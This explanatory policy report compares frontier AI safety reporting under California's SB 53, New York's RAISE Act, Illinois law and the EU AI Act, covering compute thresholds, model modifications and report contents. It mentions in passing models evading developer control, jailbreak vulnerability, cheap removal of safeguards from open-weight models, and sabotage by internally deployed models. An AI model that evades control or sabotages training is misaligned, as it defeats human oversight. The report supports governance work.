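# Mandatory safety reporting by frontier AI developers and how far the reports can be compared

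## The safety reports that frontier developers now have to make

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require these companies to report on the severe dangers of their models and what they do about them. Before these laws, companies chose whether to publish a safety report and what to include in it.

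Requiring developers to report on safety doesn't guarantee that their reports can be compared. Two companies can both report truthfully and still leave a reader unable to tell which has the more dangerous model, because they defined the danger differently or tested for it in different ways.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the US state laws use the amount of computation behind a model instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as recorded in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable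 to many tasks.

The unit here is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. The laws use the total number of operations. The same abbreviation can also mean operations per second, a measure of speed, and commentary on these laws sometimes confuses the two. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26.

Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional obligations.

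The reports concern what the state laws call catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes, for example, bad medical advice that a model gives to thousands of people one at a time.

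A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. A model report describes one model's capabilities, the risks the developer found and the safeguards it applied. Companies usually call this report a system card or model card, while the term in the state laws is "transparency report". Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

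### The four kinds of report

The other documents build on the safety framework, which SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to write. The law lists ten topics for the framework to cover, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds when one does, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft, and how it handles risks from internal deployment. The developer must publish the framework on its website and comply with it, so the company's own promises become legally binding. It must also review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

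A developer must also publish a model report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, but these reveal little about the model's dangers. Large frontier developers must add more informative material, namely summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. The law does not require them to publish the full assessments.

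Developers may black out parts of either public document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The periodic summary covers risks from internal use, which a model report may not cover. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a powerful model among its own staff for months without having to produce a model report. A large frontier developer sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's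 disaster response. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the authorities, for instance a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The deadline differs from state to state. The state may share a report with other parts of government, but in California individual incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. Instead, from 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports in anonymized and aggregated form.

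An outside reader can compare companies on two of the four documents. Officials at the receiving agency can in principle compare them on all four, though companies may submit their summaries of internal risks on different schedules.

### Which laws apply, and from when

The three state laws share most of their text. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as using the same core template. The EU AI Act instead imposes broad duties on the developers of the largest models, and companies can sign up to a Code of Practice that spells out measures and includes a chapter on safety and security.

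| Regime | Dates | Safety framework | Report on each model | Internal-use summary | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public | Public | To the Office of Emergency Services; confidential | To the Office of Emergency Services; confidential |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Public | Public | To an office within the Department of Financial Services | To the same office |
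| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | Public | Public; risk summaries in machine-readable form | To the state's emergency management and homeland security agency; confidential | To the same agency and the Attorney General; confidential |
| EU AI Act, with the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice | European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Public, in full, redacted or summarized | Model evaluation and risk assessment required | Not among the Act's listed duties | To the authorities |

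Developers' duties in California began in January 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the regimes, gives the starting date as January 2027, but that is when the state's own annual reports fall due.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but she objected that the bill was too unspecific and had already agreed changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending law repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, closely modelled on California's, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Descriptions of RAISE from 2025 therefore cover a text that never took effect. The starting date has not changed. Public.Law's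 *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), checked on 10 November 2026, still lists the article as effective on 1 January 2027.

The state laws still differ in small ways. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a side-by-side table of the three laws, lists specific exemptions from public records requests in California and Illinois but none in New York, so whether a New Yorker could obtain an incident report would presumably depend on the state's general records law.

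Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties following in 2028 (National Law Review, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the 2028 date for the framework and the audit, and the 2027 date for a registration-style disclosure statement that identifies the company and its owners. It sets no separate date for the model report, the internal-use summary or the incident report, so on a plain reading they begin with the Act in 2027. On that reading, a large developer in Illinois must spend a year summarizing risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. The gap may not matter much in practice, since a company of that size that is subject to California's law already has a framework.

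The European row is the hardest to compare with the others. According to CSIS, the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and provide cybersecurity. These requirements apply even to companies that decline to sign the voluntary Code. The EU also covers more models, because its computing threshold is ten times lower, and more hazards, because the Code adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A company's European risk assessment may therefore discuss dangers that its Californian report omits, and readers could infer nothing about the model from the omission.

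As of early December 2026, no US federal statute imposes any of these duties. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill that would cover developers training models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a rewrite on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

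A White House executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override these laws has been a statute. Another executive order, in June 2026, created what CSIS describes as a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

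California may legislate again before Congress does. In September 2026 it passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). Developers' current duties still come from SB 53.

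### From voluntary promises to law

The documents are older than the laws that require them. In May 2024 leading AI companies, 20 by CSIS's count, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and take measures to reduce those risks, but they faced no fines if they fell short.

Outside graders judged that some developers fell short. CSIS cites two assessments. The Seoul Commitment Tracker gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index found that three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both results depend on the graders' own judgment of what is good enough, although a count of three in seven is hard to explain by strict grading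 alone.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a full shutdown capability for covered models and yearly independent audits, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then commissioned a group of experts to advise on a better law. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, made transparency central to its case.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes the dilemma behind mandatory disclosure. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed to serious harm. Mandatory disclosure lets lawmakers act before choosing a remedy. Because the companies hold much of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind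 those practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and what they learn informs the next law. The slogan for this approach, which the California Report introduced, is "trust but verify".

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, took up the idea within weeks. On 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced amendments that turned SB 53 from a narrower bill into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed it on 29 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the result as a pared-down successor to the vetoed bill, without its shutdown requirement or mandatory audits.

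In the statute's findings, the legislature credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice. It explained that promises were no longer enough because not all developers reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient", and that reporting had to become "mandatory, standardized, and objective" to give government and the public timely and accurate information.

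The graders' results support the complaint that disclosures aren't "sufficient", meaning that companies disclose too little. Whether the disclosures are "consistent" with one another is a separate issue, and a legal duty to publish doesn't make them consistent.

SB 53 only partly standardizes these reports. It fixes the list of topics for a framework and the headings for a model report, and makes both compulsory, but it leaves most other choices to the developer. The capability thresholds in a framework are those "used by the large frontier developer", and the risk assessments in a model report are those the developer carried out under its own framework. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in what they disclose. Illinois also requires risk summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to collect and search, but two summaries may still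 be based on unrelated tests.

This looseness follows from the theory behind the law, which holds that companies know best how to manage the risks and that early rules tend to age badly. On that theory, prescribing one test or one threshold would be a mistake. But the looseness makes verification harder, because officials who want to learn from several companies' evidence need evidence they can combine. Ziosi treats how detailed a framework should be as one of the design choices that California still has to make.

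### Three ways to compare

How much standardization a report needs depends on what the reader wants to compare it with.

Some readers want to compare firms, for example to learn whether developer A's newest model gave more help with making a biological weapon than developer B's. This is the most demanding use of the reports. It requires both firms to mean the same thing by "help", to try equally hard to bring out what their models can do, and to report the results on the same scale.

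Other readers want to follow one firm over time, for example to check whether it has raised the level of danger at which it promises stronger safeguards since last year's framework. The firm can use its own terms for this, provided that it keeps them the same or says when it changes them. SB 53 serves these readers fairly well because it requires a developer to publish each material change to its framework, along with a justification.

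A regulator or an auditor more often checks a firm against a fixed standard, such as whether developer A's framework addresses all ten topics listed in California's law. This requires a standard written by someone other than the developer, but no second company for comparison. The current written standards are mostly lists of this kind, which let a reader identify missing topics but provide little basis for judging how well a developer addresses each one. A bill before the New York State Senate, as introduced by Senator Gounardes, would go further by directing the state's AI office to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 that set minimum standards for large frontier developers' frameworks.

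## Deciding which models trigger a report

The threshold at which a developer must report on a model also determines which reports exist to compare. If one company's model is just above the threshold and a rival's equally capable model is just below it, a reader gets one report and can conclude nothing from the absence of the other. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of who is covered among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

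### How the laws count computation

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total computation used to train and modify a model. In AGORA's text of the law, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification that the developer applies to the model.

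Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's note on New York's near-identical definition, warns developers about this case.

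The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the category that carries the Act's safety duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, on grounds such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can therefore have a European risk assessment but no American report.

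The same model may have a different computation total under each system. The EU Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 doesn't mention that computation, so a developer near the threshold could plausibly leave it out.

### Models distilled from larger ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability, while its own training takes a fraction of the computation.

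New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE bill as introduced covered any model distilled from a frontier model. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The Senate's text of the later version covered a distilled model only if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. The larger model had to have used more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

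The New York State Senate's text of the amended act keeps only the 10^26 test. Cooley notes that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. SB 53 has no distillation clause either. On a plain reading of both laws, a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26, because neither law includes the computation used to train the larger model.

Dropping the clause left an obvious gap, but the clause would have been hard to apply. A company that distills a competitor's model through its public interface may not know how much computation the competitor used. It would also have to judge whether the two models were "similar or equivalent", for which there is no agreed measure. The clause also covered only models distilled directly from those that met the computing test, not models distilled from those distilled models. A legislature reviving the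 clause could reduce the first problem by treating the larger model's published report as proof that the larger model is a frontier model.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that required 10^26 operations when the law was written requires 10^26 / r^t after t years. With r = 3, the requirement after two years is 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, which is close to the EU's threshold. With r = 6, it is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, well below that threshold.

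Estimates of r differ a lot. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary that mostly favors SB 53, says that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI reached the same figure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), but for image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed halved about every 8 months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

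| Computation needed halves every | Reduction per year | Cost after two years of a capability that cost 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The slowest and fastest rows differ by almost a factor of ten after two years. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and the compute needed to train a model that can help with a weapon or a cyberattack may fall at a different rate. So nobody can calculate today where the threshold should be in 2028. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take far fewer within two years.

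The figure predates California's law. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used the same number for some of its obligations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that required 10^26 operations in late 2023 would require about 3.7 × 10^24 by late 2026.

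Meanwhile, more models are crossing the compute threshold because developers have more and better chips. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects the law to cover a wider range of companies as a result. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

These two trends don't cancel out. A fixed threshold can require reports on large, inefficient models that are no longer remarkable while exempting a smaller, more dangerous one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave an early example of the second problem. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were below the threshold in October 2025, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (prompts that defeat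 a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results are evidence of weak safeguards rather than greater ability, but model reports are supposed to cover safeguards too.

### Why outsiders can't easily check coverage

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their models, and SB 53 doesn't require them to. The law's list of what a model report must contain includes the languages the model supports but not the amount of computation used to train it. The original RAISE bill, in the New York State Senate's text, would have required large developers to tell the Attorney General each year what their training computation cost, but the amended act doesn't.

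Outsiders therefore have to estimate the number of operations used in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, mainly uses two methods. If a developer publishes the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), analysts can multiply the two and then multiply by six to get roughly the number of operations. Otherwise, they can multiply the number of chips by the chips' top speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed that the developer achieved.

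The second method is unreliable near a legal threshold. For example, a developer might train a model for 30 days on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations and the model is covered, but at 30 percent the total is about 7.8 × 10^25 and it isn't. An outsider would normally know neither the percentage nor the exact length of the run.

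How well Epoch AI can estimate a 2026 model's training compute thus depends on what the developer discloses. It can estimate the compute of the original run fairly well for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with a published size and data count, but can offer at best a speculative range for a closed model with neither figure. Reinforcement learning makes both estimates harder because the first formula doesn't cover it and developers seldom describe its scale.

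A company's newest model is not necessarily the one that took the most computation to train. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5. A more capable model may therefore fall below a computation threshold for reporting that its predecessor crossed.

New York will give outsiders slightly more information. Cooley notes that the regulator must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The public will know which companies accept that the law covers them, but not which of their models it covers.

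One of California's November recommendations for new legislation would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That figure would not fill the gap, because it doesn't measure the computation used to train a particular model.

### New versions and "substantially modified" models

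Developers now keep changing their models after release. They may put out a point version every month, or quietly replace a model with a later checkpoint (a copy saved further along in training). SB 53 requires another report only when a version is "substantially modified", a phrase it doesn't define.

Each frontier developer decides when a modification to a model is substantial enough to require a report. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it makes this decision. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so the public may never learn what rule they used. The state could challenge an implausible decision, though it would have no statutory definition to rely on.

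Two companies that each release a model in January and update it every month until June could publish different numbers of reports while both following the law. If Company A's framework treats an update as substantial only when the new version does markedly better than the previous one on tests of dangerous capabilities, and none of its five updates does, it publishes one report. If Company B's framework treats any additional training as substantial, it publishes six. The two models may have changed by the same amount, but a reader who counted reports might conclude that Company B's model had changed more or that Company B was more open.

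Under Company A's rule, five updates that are each too small to count can also add up to a large change without triggering a new report, so by June its only report would describe a model that nobody is using anymore. Measuring each update against the last reported version would fix this. A regulator could also ask developers to list every version that a report covers and the release date of each. This would take very little work, and readers could at least see when two companies were counting differently.

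The proposed federal FRONTIER Act counts the original run and any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a court read that phrase narrowly, a developer might leave a long series of small updates out of its total. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by naming fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Models that other people modify

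Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because it makes the model available to third parties for use, modification or copying. The original developer of an open-weight frontier model must therefore produce a report. It is much less clear who must produce one when someone else modifies the model.

To be a frontier developer under SB 53, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. Suppose Company C takes an open-weight model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. The resulting model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but Company C supplied only a tiny part of them. On the most natural reading, Company C isn't a frontier developer and has no obligations under the law.

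Law firms agree on the easy cases. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's matching definition as excluding companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models. For less clear cases, Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain a frontier model to check whether the law applies.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set a numerical threshold instead. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the original training computation. For Company C, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so the company would be exempt in Europe as well.

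This gap matters because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation. The original report would still describe a model that refuses dangerous requests, while the version in circulation would no longer refuse them, and nobody would have to publish a correction. Requiring a full report from every small modifier would be excessive, since most adapt models for harmless purposes. It would be more sensible to require the original developer to test how easily others can remove the safeguards, and to report the result before releasing the weights.

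### Alternatives to a computing line

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The Department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment if the law will apply, how simple that decision is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and views from academics, industry and others.

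A computing threshold does well on the first two criteria. A developer plans its chips and training time in advance, so it can usually predict whether a model's training total will cross the threshold. The threshold does badly on external verifiability, partly because the legislature chose not to require every model report to state that total. If reports had to give it, even as a broad band such as "1 to 3 × 10^26", outsiders could check it against what they know about the company's data centers. Companies would object that the figure reveals commercial strategy, but a band reveals much less than an exact number.

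A capability test would instead cover any model that reached a certain score on, say, a set of cyberattack tasks. Its great advantage is that it measures something close to the danger itself, and it wouldn't become obsolete if training got cheaper. It could also catch specialized models, such as those for biology, that fall outside a definition limited to general-purpose ones. But a developer learns the score only after paying to train the model. Someone must also decide which developers have to test their models. If all of them must, thousands of small developers will be testing models that pose no serious risk. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could test its model half-heartedly, and outsiders without access to the model would struggle to detect this.

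Letting a regulator designate models covers cases that the rule's drafters didn't foresee. The EU, for example, could designate an efficient model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations if there were good evidence that it was dangerous. The public can easily verify which models are designated if the regulator publishes its list, as the EU Act requires. But a developer can't predict a discretionary decision before it starts training, and the regulator has to know about a model before it can designate it. Discretion can also keep the standard entirely out of public view. Mondaq notes that a recent federal order on voluntary arrangements for frontier models sets no computing threshold and leaves the determination to the director of the National Security Agency.

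A mixed test uses computation to decide who gets a closer look, and other evidence to decide who owes a full report. The press article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* describes a policy report that endorses this approach. The report treats computation as an inexpensive "initial filter" and considers early risk evaluations and assessments of downstream impact key. A mixed test is more complicated, and companies could dispute each stage. Like a test based on computation alone, it also misses efficient models unless the first threshold is low enough to catch them.

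The most defensible design by the Department's criteria would probably keep a computing threshold, require developers to disclose their computing totals in bands, and add a narrow power to designate models below the threshold, with published reasons. Most developers would still know in advance whether they were covered. Capability tests would be used as evidence for designation, so not every small developer would have to run them.

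### Who can move the line

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. Those recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a new law, though Orrick describes SB 53 as "designed to evolve". The Reason Foundation expects SB 53 to need repeated updates.

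The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this with New York, where the regulator can make rules directly. The regulator probably can't use that power to replace the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute. The amended act has the regulator include any recommended changes to the law in its annual report, starting in 2028. The European Commission has more freedom because it can amend the AI Act's threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

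Changing the threshold makes reports harder to compare over time. If California lowered it to 10^25 operations and the number of reports tripled, the increase would not show whether AI had become more dangerous. A regulator that changes the threshold should therefore publish counts under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on the three definitions by 1 June 2026. On 7 August, California's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

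The recommendations Newsom released in November are a separate document, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* identifies as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written by the Government Operations Agency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters list proposals on independent testing, incident reports and emergency shutdowns, among other things. None of these proposals would change the 10^26 figure.

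## Choosing what every report must contain

SB 53 has a short list of what a model report must contain. In AGORA's text of the law, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its safety framework.

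A reader could easily put the seven facts for two companies side by side, but even the release date is less informative than it looks, because it doesn't show how long the company's own staff had been using the model. The list of languages would be more useful if the developer also had to state which ones it had tested its safeguards in.

Differences in danger would show up in the four summaries, which only large developers must provide. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but that limit applies only to the summaries, and smaller frontier developers must still report the seven facts.

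The item on outside evaluators is what remains of a stronger proposal. In July 2025, according to CSIS, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the bill passed. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

### What the European report adds

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the EU's Code of Practice, has a much longer list. A company that signs the Code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

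| Topic | SB 53 (large developers) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Seven basic facts | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data, and the versions in use or on the market |
| Intended behavior | Intended uses and restrictions | Principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a user writes anything) |
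| Tests | Summary of results | All relevant results, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of involvement | Their available reports and the access they had, or a justification for using none |
| Decision to release | Not listed | Detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold |
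| Internal use | Separate confidential summary | How the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| Security | Not listed, but may count among the "other steps" | Security goal, measures taken and how they meet the goal |
| Next six months | Not listed | Planned development techniques and how future versions may differ |
| Updates | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Update when the reasons for release no longer hold, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models |

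The European entry on the decision to release is probably the most useful addition. Suppose a company releases a model because, in tests, the model couldn't break into a corporate network without expert help. If the company must state that its decision depends on this finding, and someone later shows that the model can break in alone, readers of the report will know that the company needs to reconsider. Under SB 53, a company can summarize the test result without explaining how much its decision depended on it.

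The description of intended behavior, which GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* calls a "model spec", has a similar use. If a model helps with a request that a rival's model refuses, outsiders need the description to tell whether a safeguard failed or the company meant the model to help.

The Code still doesn't make reports uniform. It lists topics but mostly doesn't fix the form of the answers, and it allows the level of detail to vary with the risk. The EU has a standard form for more routine information, but not for describing a model's dangers. DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models* describes this "Model Documentation Form", which covers key characteristics such as a model's architecture. The form belongs to the Code's transparency chapter, whose documentation duties concern all providers of general-purpose models, according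 to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

Other frameworks agree on the broad topics too. CSIS compared nine of them: six US state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. But they differ on which businesses and model sizes they cover, which hazards count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

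This agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent judgments would be because, as CSIS explains, many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups helped shape the texts. The agreement also concerns which tasks a developer must perform, so two developers can each assess risk, as all nine frameworks call for, and produce assessments that have nothing in common.

The EU Code and SB 53 overlap enough to make a common report practical. METR, an organization that tests AI models, draws on both in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which includes a part on what model reports should contain. A company could therefore plan one set of documents around both systems and add the extra European material where needed.

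### How much detail a summary requires

SB 53 doesn't define "summary", and it lets a developer comply by putting the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. This leaves three choices to each company.

Each developer chooses the layout of its report, so one may describe outside testing in a separate chapter while another covers it across sections on biology and cybersecurity. The developer also decides how long and detailed the report is, because the law sets no minimum for either. It largely chooses the definitions too, because the assessments it must summarize are those it made under its own framework.

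For example, Company A might write, "We assessed the model for biological risk and concluded that it remains below our threshold." Company B might write 30 pages on the experts it consulted, the tasks it set and the cases where the model did better than expected. Both companies have summarized an assessment and its result. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Company A's sentence may be true.

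Lawyers' descriptions of the required contents do not always match the statute. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says a large developer's report must summarize the model's "capabilities, limitations" and the results of safety assessments. Neither "capabilities" nor "limitations" appears in the statute's list. Most developers would probably cover both anyway, but one that didn't could cite the statute's text to justify the omission.

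A longer list of required topics doesn't settle how thoroughly companies must cover them. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes another Californian law, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 categories of information. The law doesn't define how much detail is enough, and Mondaq found no official guidance on where adequate disclosure ends and the loss of trade secrets begins.

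Two public statements from 2026 show how disclosures about internal use differ when companies choose their own wording. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes both as examples of what developers already disclose. OpenAI wrote in a product announcement that its research team had used its Codex coding model to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

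OpenAI's sentence names a task but not how widely staff used the model, while Anthropic's gives a rough extent and period of use but no task. A reader can't tell from these sentences which company relied more on its model or gave it more sensitive work. The companies may well have explained more elsewhere, but the reader would have to search for it, and missing detail in one document wouldn't show that the company had less to report.

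### Reporting on models used inside the company

SB 53 doesn't list what large developers must put in the periodic summaries of internal risk that they send to the Office of Emergency Services. The duty covers "any assessment" the developer made, so a developer that made none in a quarter could presumably argue that it had nothing to send.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what every report must contain. They define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. This is sensible, since a model that writes faulty training code for its successor can do the same damage either way.

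They sort the disclosures into four categories. The first is capabilities, which includes how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal AI use they account for. This information would show outsiders how quickly the company is advancing before it releases anything, which a public report on an already released model can't do.

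Information on usage covers which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This helps readers estimate how much damage an error or sabotage could do. A model that suggests code for an engineer to check poses a smaller risk than one that changes the next model's training data overnight.

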